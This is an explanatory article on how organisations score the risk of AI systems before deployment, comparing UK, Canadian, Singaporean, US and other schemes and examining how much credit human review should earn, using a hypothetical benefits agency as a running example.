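# Assessing the risk of an AI system before deployment: how potential harm is scored and what human review contributes

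## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is for

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could do and what must happen before an organisation uses it. The assessor describes the system, lists the ways it could hurt someone, rates each of them and recommends whether to go ahead. The result is usually a risk rating, given as a number or as a level such as low, medium or high. The rating determines how much scrutiny the system gets and which safeguards its owner must add. One of the most common safeguards is a person who checks the system's output before it takes effect, and most rating schemes treat a system as safer when it has this check.

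Pre-deployment risk assessment grew out of banking and privacy law. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on the losses that faulty statistical models can cause. By then, governments had for years used privacy impact assessments, in which a public body answers a set of questions before it starts a project with personal data. At the end of the 2010s, Canada's government applied the idea to automated decisions with a scored questionnaire. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted a draft of its own tool, according to its page *About the AI impact assessment tool*, and published guidance for the current version in December 2025. Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026, with duties that start in 2027 and 2028, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker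 of new regulation.

### Who assesses, and who signs

Major developers assess their own new models before release to decide whether to add safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and in 2025 several of them added filters against requests about weapons development. The results of these assessments can be inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections although its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. The company could not rule out that further testing would show it.

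An organisation can use a risk assessment to decide whether to deploy an AI system. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian Government agencies, an assessing officer rates the risks and makes a recommendation, and an approving officer with suitable authority reviews the analysis and decides whether to endorse it. If every risk is low, the assessment can end there. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer must carry out a full assessment, change the system's scope or function until the risks are low, or drop the project. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) examines, will place a related duty on public bodies, requiring them to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying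 it.

Whoever signs off a risk assessment needs a standard to judge it against. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) uses risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, which a department's board ideally approves before any team plans its safeguards. Under *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK's general guidance on public-sector risk, managers who run a service own its risks, a risk or compliance function supports and monitors them, and internal auditors evaluate both. This separation is useful here because a manager with a backlog to clear has a reason to judge the safeguards favourably.

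Some assessments use an independent auditor. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes one such assessment, of a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. The auditor had documents and interviews from both the supplier and the municipality, and examined what the supplier had declared about the tool and how the tool might shift responsibilities and decisions inside the municipality.

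Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, found that new US laws and bills on outside review centre on the largest developers and on catastrophic risks. Illinois will require annual audits of those developers from 2028. California's law of September 2026 sets out how a reviewer can earn state recognition, but does not require anyone to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that ordinary uses need independent review too. They work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the answer, but their criteria for when a use needs review look sensible: severe or irreversible harm, sensitive data, vulnerable people, and little existing oversight.

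The final decision usually covers the conditions of use as well as whether to release the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the developer's decision as whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. *AI-GRACE* (2026) contains a method for assessing agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools. That assessment ends either in a set of limits within which the system may operate or in a refusal to authorise it. For a system that handles benefit claims, the limits might specify which type of benefit it may handle, which version of the model it may use and who must approve each result.

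A deployment decision becomes outdated over time. The UK Government suggests that teams reassess risk after trial releases and when the underlying model changes, and wants risk management to continue until the system is retired.

### One model, two ratings

Suppose an agency licenses a language model for two jobs. In the first, it drafts notes of internal meetings. A mistake there irritates the attendees, but they remember what happened and can correct it. In the second, it reads applications for a benefit and recommends whether to pay. Although the developer's test results and the filters are the same for both jobs, a mistake in the second can leave someone without money for rent.

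Assessors distinguish a model from a use of it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. They would tie any finding to specifics including the version, the permitted uses, the affected people, the data and who has authority to decide, so a finding for one setting would not automatically apply to another. On this view, an agency needs a new assessment if it removes an officer from a process or halves the officer's time per case, even if the software has not changed.

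The Digital Transformation Agency draws a similar boundary. The Australian policy excludes incidental uses such as grammar checks, and covers uses that materially influence administrative decisions about people or that involve personal or sensitive data by design. Meeting notes aren't automatically exempt, because notes of a case conference about a claimant's illness hold much the same information as the claim.

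Even a good assessment of the software does not cover the institution that will use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public systems, reports operational cases in which delayed approvals, gaps in referral and limits on data sharing determined how the projects turned out. A developer's summary of its model, or an assessment under NIST's AI risk framework, would not have revealed those problems. The paper proposes assessing the institution before a pilot begins, with a team that includes frontline operators and an external reviewer.

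### A benefits agency and its two errors

A hypothetical public agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month. An AI system reads each application, including the applicant's medical records, and recommends granting or refusing it. An officer sees the recommendation and signs the decision.

The system's two main errors are wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. A wrongful refusal denies the benefit to someone who qualifies. That person loses income, perhaps for months, and has to prepare an appeal while ill. A wrongful grant pays someone who does not qualify. This costs the public money at first, but the recipient may have to repay it later if the agency notices the error.

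The errors also differ in how likely people are to report them. People who are wrongly refused have a reason to complain, though some lack the strength or don't know how, while people who are wrongly approved may not realize there was a mistake. An agency that counts complaints will therefore miss some wrongful refusals and nearly all wrongful approvals.

Under the Australian standard, set by the Digital Transformation Agency, an AI system that recommends a decision to a human is likely to have a material influence on it, even if an officer signs the decision. The standard also counts providing a statutory benefit as a legal effect. People affected in this way should be told that AI was involved and how they can challenge the result.

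### Severity, likelihood and what safeguards remove

Severity is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. (Many schemes call severity "impact" or "consequence".) In the UK Government's toolkit a team scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk score = likelihood × impact

A likelihood of 1 means a probability under 5%, and a likelihood of 5 means one over 80%. The scale gives no period or number of cases for these percentages, and this omission matters a lot for a busy service. Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends refusal in 3% of applications. For a single application, the error is "rare" and its likelihood scores 1. Over a month, the system will make about 300 wrong recommendations, so the chance of at least one is almost 100% and the likelihood scores 5. With an impact of 4, the system scores either 4 or 20 overall. Using the monthly count seems more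 honest for a service that handles thousands of people, and an assessor should at least record which basis they used.

Inherent risk is the risk of a system before the assessor counts any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. Schemes differ on which safeguards inherent risk leaves out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's consultation text, as summarized in the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, defines it as the risk before appropriate controls apply. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency instead assumes that existing baseline controls are in place and leaves out only new or additional ones. In the benefits agency, an officer already signed every decision before the AI system was introduced. An Australian assessor could reasonably count that signature as a baseline control, in which case the inherent risk rating would already be lowered to account for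 human review.

An earlier version of the Australian guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, more openly allowed mitigations to lower risk ratings. Officials rated each risk after taking mitigations into account, and could avoid a full assessment by changing the "risk controls" until every risk was low. The current guidance allows them to change only the scope or function for that purpose.

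The choice between inherent and residual ratings can also determine who reviews a project. According to the WA Government, a project in Western Australia goes to the state's AI Advisory Board if its residual risk is mid-range or higher, or if its cost or funding source requires it. A project team that overestimates how much a human reviewer reduces risk could therefore stay below the risk threshold and avoid scrutiny from the people best placed to question that estimate. Australia's federal rule avoids this problem because a high inherent rating triggers review by a governance body.

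### Three places for a person

Autonomy is the extent to which a system's output takes effect without a person's decision. Raters usually judge it by where people are involved in the process, and there are at least three quite different possibilities.

A person may approve each output before it takes effect, which is called human review or human in the loop. The benefits agency uses this arrangement, with 10,000 signatures a month. The system may instead act by default while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. In the agency, refusal letters would go out automatically, and a supervisor could halt them if the number suddenly doubled. Or a person may review only overall results, such as a monthly table of refusal rates with a sample of closed files. That person can have the system corrected for the next month, but last month's refusals stand unless someone reopens them.

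The arrangements catch different mistakes. An officer reviewing one file can notice that the system misread a doctor's letter, but will probably never notice that it refuses people with one particular illness twice as often as it should. A monthly table could show that immediately. Requiring approval of each output nominally gives the system the least autonomy, and it is the only one of the three arrangements that can stop an individual error before it reaches the applicant, but it does not replace the other two.

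All of this falls under human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They add that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who reads only the recommendation and then signs has formally approved the output, but the system has in effect made the decision.

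### How often does the reviewer catch the error?

Rating schemes tend to treat human review as reducing risk. In the UK Government's toolkit, a department with a minimal appetite for fairness risk may still consider a project if "significant steps are taken to eliminate the risk, such as human-in-the-loop". For poor accuracy, the toolkit lists a policy on the required level of human involvement as a way to limit the risk. It also lists telling users that they are responsible for verifying the outputs, which it classes as transference, meaning that the risk shifts to somebody else. An agency that holds its officers responsible for the decisions they sign shifts the blame to them, but this reduces wrongful refusals only if the officers catch some of them.

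Whether human review justifies a lower risk rating depends on the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. With 300 wrongful recommendations to refuse each month, an agency whose officers catch 90% of them still wrongly denies 30 applicants a benefit, while one whose officers catch 20% wrongly denies 240. A scheme that lowers the rating because an officer signs would give both agencies the same reduction, though one wrongly refuses eight times as many people. Officers can also add errors by replacing a correct recommendation with an incorrect one, which is called a wrong override. In *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government warns that even a carefully designed control might not have its intended effect and can introduce new risks. An assessor who has only a diagram of the process with an officer in it does not know the catch rate.

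## Scoring data sensitivity, autonomy and consequences

An assessor has to rate a system's risk before deciding how far an officer's check should lower that rating. The rating usually draws on four inputs: how sensitive the data are, how autonomously the system acts, how many people it affects and how badly an error would hurt them. The assessor scores each input and combines the scores using a rule. Schemes with different rules can give the same system different risk levels even when everyone agrees on the facts.

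### Classes of data sensitivity

Data sensitivity is how much harm would result if the data a system uses were exposed, misused or wrong. Many organisations already sort their data into security classes, and an AI assessment can reuse these. The University of California AI Council's *AI Risk Assessment Process*, a guide to the university's administrative uses of AI, relies on four classes, from P1 (least sensitive) to P4 (most sensitive). Staff classify the model's training data, the data users enter and the system's outputs. Outputs need their own check because a reader may be able to infer someone's identity, or private facts about them, from results that look harmless.

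The risk depends on what happens to the data as well as on their class. The Council rates the risk higher if the university's data will train the model or if the system retains users' queries, and lower if the contract gives the university its own isolated copy of the system and sets a date for deleting the data. Two benefits agencies with identical medical records could therefore reasonably arrive at different ratings if one agency's supplier keeps the records and the other's doesn't.

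Removing names and other identifiers is a common safeguard, and the Council lists it as a mitigating factor for P3 and P4 data. But the Council also lists it as an aggravating factor for bias, because de-identified data can be less accurate. The benefits agency couldn't rely on this safeguard much, because its officers have to know whose claim they are deciding.

Security classes reflect the harm from exposing data better than the harm from errors in it. An applicant can lose the benefit because of an out-of-date doctor's letter, even if nobody outside the agency sees the letter. An agency that reuses its security classes for an AI assessment should add a rating for how complete and current the records are.

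### Scales of autonomy

Military engineers were scoring the autonomy of software well before the current AI schemes appeared. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is a standard for eliminating hazards in military systems, or minimising the risk where that isn't possible. In a passage quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, the standard explains that software is generally specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. The standard therefore considers how much control the software has over the hardware and how severe an accident could be.

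Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard, lists its five categories of control.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone to detect a fault and step in before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
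| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety information |

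For each identified hazard, engineers choose the control category and combine it with one of four severity levels: catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. The resulting index determines how deeply and broadly they must analyze and test the software. If they complete that work successfully, they use the results to reassess the risk. Otherwise, the hazard receives a risk level that reflects the missing work.

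The categories are for hardware, but they help in assessing the autonomy of the benefits system. Category 4 is ruled out, even though the system only informs an officer's decision, because when it wrongly recommends refusal, the applicant loses the benefit unless the officer notices and rejects the recommendation. Category 3 doesn't quite fit either, because it requires independent protections, and an officer who reads only the system's summary of a medical file has no independent source of information. What must happen to prevent the harm seems a better test of autonomy than who signs the decision.

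An agent's autonomy depends heavily on which tools it may use. Suppose the benefits agency turned its system into an agent. If the agent could only read case files and write a recommendation, it could still mislead an officer. If it could also edit the files, it could alter the evidence the officer relies on. Permission to send letters or stop payments would let it affect applicants directly. An assessor should rate permissions together as well as individually, because an agent that can both read medical records and send email can disclose the records, which neither permission alone would allow.

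Permissions also differ in how easily someone can reverse their effects. An officer can delete a draft in seconds. Restoring an edited file takes longer and is possible only if the agency kept the earlier version. The agency can restart a payment it stopped by mistake, but this does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. For each permission, the assessor could record the worst action it allows, how soon somebody would notice and how much of the harm they could then undo.

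Not all schemes treat autonomy as a separate input. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) classifies autonomy as a component of impact, since a failure does more damage when no one is overseeing the system, and model complexity as a component of likelihood. This separation prevents an assessor from counting a vague factor such as "system complexity" twice, once for making failures worse and once for making them more likely.

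### How many people, and how badly

Severity scales give a number to harms that have little in common. The UK Government's toolkit, for example, sets thresholds for five levels of impact. An extra cost to citizens of less than £1,000 is "negligible" and scores 1, while a cost above £100,000 is "catastrophic" and scores 5. A delay in accessing a service scores 1 if it lasts less than an hour and 5 if it lasts more than 24 hours.

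These thresholds work badly for the benefits agency. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant waits three months for a successful appeal and spends £900 on interest and travel. The delay scores 5 and the cost scores 1. But £900 is not negligible to someone who depends on the benefit, and a 24-hour limit would make almost any delay in a benefit decision catastrophic. The numbers look more suitable for an outage of an online service. An agency that uses the table should replace them with thresholds based on how much delay and expense would seriously harm its applicants.

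The toolkit also doesn't specify whether the cost is for one person or for everyone together. If an error costs each of 10,000 applicants £20, the cost per person scores 1 and the total of £200,000 scores 5. Using the total treats many small losses the same as one person losing £200,000, while using the cost per person ignores how many people are affected. Recording the number of people and the harm to each separately is more informative.

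Some harms, such as effects on public trust or fairness, have no natural unit. For these, the UK Government tells teams to consult stakeholders and experts and assign a sensible score. This is reasonable, but the score goes into the same calculation as a measured delay or cost, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell the measured parts from the guesses.

### Four ways to combine the ratings

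The simplest method is to add points. If the benefits agency rates each input from 1 to 5, it might give data sensitivity 5, autonomy 2, number of people 5 and severity 4, for a total of 16 out of 20. Addition is easy to explain and gives every input some influence, but low ratings can offset a high one. A system that scores 5 for severity and 1 for everything else totals 8, the same as a system that scores 2 throughout. The University of California AI Council allows its campuses to use scores from 1 to 5 but warns them against relying solely on a total, because it can obscure a significant risk.

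Murphy and Matthews add points within a single risk. An assessor starts at 1 and adds one level for each relevant factor. In their example, a possible data exposure has an impact of at least 4 because three factors apply: many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. The scale ends at 5, so factors beyond a fourth would not raise the rating.

A second method combines severity and likelihood in a matrix, or multiplies them, as the UK Government's toolkit does. This prevents a trivial harm from scoring highly just because it is common. A department can also weight the scores by its priorities, for instance by giving less weight to financial risk and more to people's ability to contest a decision. Likelihood is difficult to estimate. The UK Government acknowledges that new AI projects lack historical data, and recommends combining any available records with model tests, expert judgement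 and trials. For software, MIL-STD-882E avoids this problem by using how much control the software has instead of a probability.

Murphy and Matthews suggest a version of the multiplication that also takes account of safeguards, with each component rated from 1 to 5:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Under this formula, a safeguard with the top rating of 5 reduces any risk to zero, and one with the lowest rating of 1 still reduces it by 20%. Neither result is plausible when the safeguard is an officer assigned to check recommendations, because even a very good officer misses some errors and an officer who never reads the file removes no risk.

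The third method sets the rating by the worst single factor. When a risk could have several outcomes, the UK Government allows a team either to weight them or to use the highest impact score. For the applicant who waited three months and spent £900, equal weights would give an impact of 3, while the highest score gives 5. Australia's threshold assessment is similar, since one medium risk is enough to require further action. With this method, several mild harms can't offset a severe one. But it may put a large share of systems at the top level, and fixing any problem except the worst doesn't improve the rating.

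US bank regulators also let one factor raise a rating. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It judges a model's "materiality" by its exposure and purpose, and either can warrant more rigorous oversight. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is judged qualitatively, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier. For an immaterial model, a bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

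SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the regulators, they are new and changing rapidly. Each bank therefore has to use its own risk management and governance practices to decide which controls these systems need. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Because the guidance defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, a benefits agency that copied the method would have to extend the definition to cover harm to applicants.

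The fourth method is the yes/no gate, a condition that triggers a particular step regardless of any score. A University of California campus might name specific risks that need further discussion if nobody has mitigated them, or set a maximum number of unmitigated risks. The benefits agency could require a full review of any system that uses medical records to recommend a decision with legal effect. Gates depend on careful wording, though, and they don't rank the systems that trigger them. They probably work best alongside a score, covering the few circumstances that an agency never wants good answers elsewhere to offset.

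### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring as of May 2026. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
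| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions, so a project that scored every available point for impact and for the decision, and none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. That would place it at Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would have this profile, but the example shows how much the total depends on things other than harm to people.

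Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points: 10 for consultations and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They affect the result in only one way:

- if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw score
- if it is 80% or more, current score = 0.85 × raw score

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement.

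Suppose the benefits system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it at Level III, "high impact". Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the agency needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II.

A single mitigation point can thus decide the level, even if it has little to do with applicants. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a department could earn one point by preparing a concept case for the government's IT architecture board. An agency with 62 points gets the same deduction as one with 77, while an agency with 61 gets none.

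The deduction changes the level only for projects fairly close to a boundary. It moves projects with raw scores from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, but a project with 110 points drops from 65% to 55% and stays at Level III. No project can fall by more than one level, which limits the damage from overly generous mitigation answers. The boundaries are slightly unclear because the published ranges skip from 50% to 51%, and a score of 85 is 50.3%. Rounding to whole percentages would put 85 at Level II and 86 at Level III.

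Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the system's level, and carrying out the measures that the level requires does not. This is sensible, because meeting the requirements would otherwise start to remove them.

The instruction for missing information is harder to defend. If officials don't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. In the earlier version, using data from several sources and connecting to other IT systems each added 4 points. If those values still hold and the benefits agency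 doesn't know the answer to either question, its raw score would be 82 (49%) instead of 90, which would put the system at Level II even with no safeguards.

The University of California has the opposite rule, that staff should consider something a risk if they lack the information to assess it or a supplier refuses to disclose that information. This gives everyone a reason to find out, whereas the Canadian rule rewards a team for not asking. The second assessment before production should resolve many of the unknowns, but some may persist, particularly about a supplier's model. The university's rule is better for a system that decides people's income.

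### A published assessment

Canadian departments must publish their results, so outsiders can see how the questionnaire works in practice. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that sorts older Employment Insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. That version had around 80 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, compared with 106 in 2026, so the system's score is not comparable with the current maximum of 169.

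The department received about 300,000 recalculations a year before the pandemic, when the number rose to more than 1.7 million. Its machine learning model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the rest. Staff would check a random sample of the closed claims, and an officer would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it.

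The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, which put it at Level I. Of the 30 risk points, 18 came from questions about data, including 4 each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", which added 1 point. It also answered that the stakes were not very high and that its clients were not particularly vulnerable.

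Those answers are debatable. The department reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and described the worst case as a claim that deserves a higher benefit but is labeled "no change". That claimant would be underpaid and might have no reason to inquire. Whether the economic impact is small depends on the amount of money involved, which the assessment doesn't give.

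The written explanations are also weak. The department used the same paragraph to justify its answers on how long the effects last, on rights and freedoms, and on equality, dignity and privacy. That paragraph is about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for other work, with nothing about what a mistaken closure would do to a claimant. The department also accepted 4 risk points because the system connects to other IT systems, then took 1 mitigation point because the information stays in a closed system with no connections. There may be an innocent explanation, such as two different readings of "system", but a reviewer should have asked for it.

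This is one assessment from an older version, so it can't show how common such problems are, but it does show the value of publishing the answers along with the score. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye's August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, gives another example. An immigration lawyer learned from a document published with a different assessment that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system categorised applicants. He could not have learned this from the score alone, which is only a level from I to IV.

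### Where the scores mislead

Scores from 1 to 5 are ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order. On the UK Government's scales, a 55% chance of losing £12,000 has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2, so it scores 8. A 4% chance of losing £2 million has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, so it scores 5. The average loss is £6,600 for the first risk and £80,000 for the second, so a team that worked from the highest score down would deal with the smaller risk first.

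The distortion comes from the width of the categories. Each threshold on the toolkit's scale of financial loss is four or five times the one below, yet crossing it adds only one point. The top category has no upper limit, so losses of £2 million and £200 million both score 5. Weighting the scores doesn't solve this, because losses in the same category still get the same score. When a team has probabilities and amounts, it should calculate with those and use the categories only to present the result.

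A project team that scores its own system may rate its risk too low. Murphy and Matthews point out that a high rating can delay deployment or require spending on controls, and that project teams tend to be optimistic even without such pressure. An early estimate can also anchor later ones, so that once a colleague has called a system low risk, new information may shift the rating less than it should.

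Kaye interviewed two members of the Canadian team that runs the questionnaire, after departments had published 22 assessments. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the quality varied but thought it had improved. IT departments had often overseen the earlier assessments, and he suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to complete them. Departments did not have to work with his team, but he thought the assessments were more robust when they did.

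Murphy and Matthews would replace broad judgements with 64 checkable factors. An assessor would establish whether anyone has tested for bias, what the tests found and whether the application is new, instead of estimating the likelihood of a biased result. An outsider can verify those answers, and after an incident an auditor can see which of them were wrong. Murphy and Matthews expect the factors to make ratings more consistent between assessors, but they say the framework still needs testing in real organisations. Assessors must also still judge which factors are relevant and how many of them justify a rating of 5.

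An agency can test consistency by having two teams independently score the same system from the same documents. If one team gave the benefits system 90 points and the other gave it 84, the first result would be Level III and the second Level II. Different answers to just two questions could produce that gap. The agency could compare the answers to find which questions the teams had read differently, then clarify those questions before assessing anything else.

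### A score for sorting cases

Defenders of coarse scores can reply that the critics expect too much precision. Dawn Hall, the other official in Kaye's article, explained that the Canadian score is meant to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. Her team sets each question's points by its importance relative to the other questions, not by measurements of harm. On this view, the score only has to separate projects that need close scrutiny from those that need little. An organisation with many systems and few specialists has to do this somehow, and applying a crude method to every system is better than leaving the choice to each project manager.

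This is a good defence for most projects. A system with a true score of 110 could be scored 15 points too high or too low and still be at Level III. The defence is much less convincing near a boundary, especially since the errors are unlikely to be random. Optimistic teams and the rule on unknown answers both push scores down. An agency can compensate by placing any project within, say, ten points of a higher level in that level, or by having someone outside the team check borderline cases. With the ten-point margin, the benefits system, at 76.5 points after the deduction, would remain at Level III.

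Using scores to sort systems also doesn't justify treating a lower score as a measured reduction in harm. When the benefits agency earns its 62nd mitigation point, its score falls by 15%, but the number of people it wrongly refuses may not change.

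## How rating schemes give credit for human review

Rating schemes and laws treat human review in four ways. It can lower the system's own score, or count as a safeguard that reduces the risk after the system is scored. Some schemes make it compulsory when the score is high, and under some laws it exempts the system from the rule. Requirements for the reviewing officer range from training and authority to little more than being present.

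### Review that lowers the system's own score

Under guidelines issued on 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects financial institutions to rate the risk of each use of AI. In the November 2025 draft, the rating covered at least impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance includes both the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight in the process, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. MAS had already recommended the same approach to banks, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*. Under the final guidelines, institutions consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy granted to the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A bank whose staff approve every loan could therefore give a model a lower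 rating than a bank that lets the same model approve loans by itself.

Some institutions wanted reliance to matter more. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms and banks, asked MAS to base the rating mainly on impact and reliance, not complexity, because a simple model can do clients serious harm while a complex internal tool may do none. The point about complexity is reasonable, but the change would increase the credit for human review. With equal weights, reliance would go from a third of the rating to half, and it's the factor a firm can most easily lower by adding a reviewer.

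Human review may also be too common to justify a discount. CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, predicted that even the minimum policies would require human review of AI outputs. If every institution must have a reviewer, having one doesn't distinguish a safer system from a riskier one.

Lehigh University's online tool scores an AI system's risk as the average of six sliders, which the assessor sets from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. One slider is for human oversight, and moving it across its whole range changes the score by 1.5 points. Another, "scope", rates the AI's share of the work, from offering one suggestion (1) to doing the whole task by itself (10).

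Suppose the benefits agency plans to send refusals automatically. It scores scope and oversight at 9, transparency at 6, stakes at 8, bias at 7 and privacy at 9, for an average of 8.0. The agency then adds an officer to sign each decision and lowers the oversight score to 3, so the average falls to 7.0. If it also lowers the scope score to 5, because the system now only recommends decisions, the average is 6.3.

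Lehigh University suggests scoring a proposal twice in this way, before and after adding safeguards, and describes the drop as a "measurable reduction". But the tool measures only the change in the sliders, not how many wrongful refusals the officer catches. The university warns that the result depends on the honesty of the person setting the sliders, and that one very high slider is a problem even if the average looks acceptable.

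The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter version of the same idea in its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance assesses a model's risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

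In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose, so both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is lower.

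The FDA lowers the score when a decision also rests on other evidence, which a reviewer may or may not supply. An officer who reads the doctor's letters before deciding on a benefit has evidence apart from the system's recommendation, but if the officer reads only the system's summary, the model's influence remains high even though a person signs the decision. Other evidence is a better basis for a lower score than the number of people in the process.

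### Review as a safeguard

Human review can also count as a safeguard that reduces a system's residual risk. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS includes human oversight among the controls it expects institutions to apply and regularly review. Hogan Lovells explains that, under the draft guidelines, the people who monitor an AI system should have the necessary capabilities and authority, and the institution should design the system so that they can oversee it.

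An industry handbook offers more practical help. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations developed it with MAS, which published it in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its 17 recommendations, each with suggested practices, cover governance, risk management, the stages of an AI system's life, and staff skills and infrastructure. Like the guidelines, the handbook is not binding. MAS lets institutions decide how best to meet its expectations, so each must judge for itself how much its reviewers reduce the risk.

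That judgement is a claim about the catch rate, even if the assessor doesn't express it as one. In Murphy and Matthews' formula, a control effectiveness of 4 out of 5 removes 80% of the risk. At the benefits agency, where the system wrongly recommends refusal 300 times a month, a 4 means that officers will catch about 240 of these errors, so an assessor who doubts that figure shouldn't give a 4.

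The Singapore guidelines' expectations on risk assessment apply from October 2027, and those on controls throughout an AI system's life, including human oversight, apply a year later. During that year, an institution could lower a system's risk rating because staff approve its outputs, before MAS expects their oversight to meet its standards. A cautious institution would apply both sets of expectations together.

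### One officer, counted twice

The MAS draft counts human oversight both as part of reliance, which helps determine a system's inherent risk, and as a control that lowers the residual risk. But inherent risk is supposed to be the risk before controls. An assessor who follows both instructions literally can give the same reviewer credit twice.

The benefits agency's score of 16 out of 20 from the previous section shows the effect. It included only 2 points for autonomy, because an officer signs every decision. If refusals went out automatically, autonomy would be 5 and the total 19. Now suppose another team lists "officer reviews each recommendation" as a safeguard and deducts 3 points:

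| Treatment of the officer | Score |
|---|---|
| No credit | 19 |
| Lower autonomy score only | 16 |
| Lower autonomy score and safeguard deduction | 13 |

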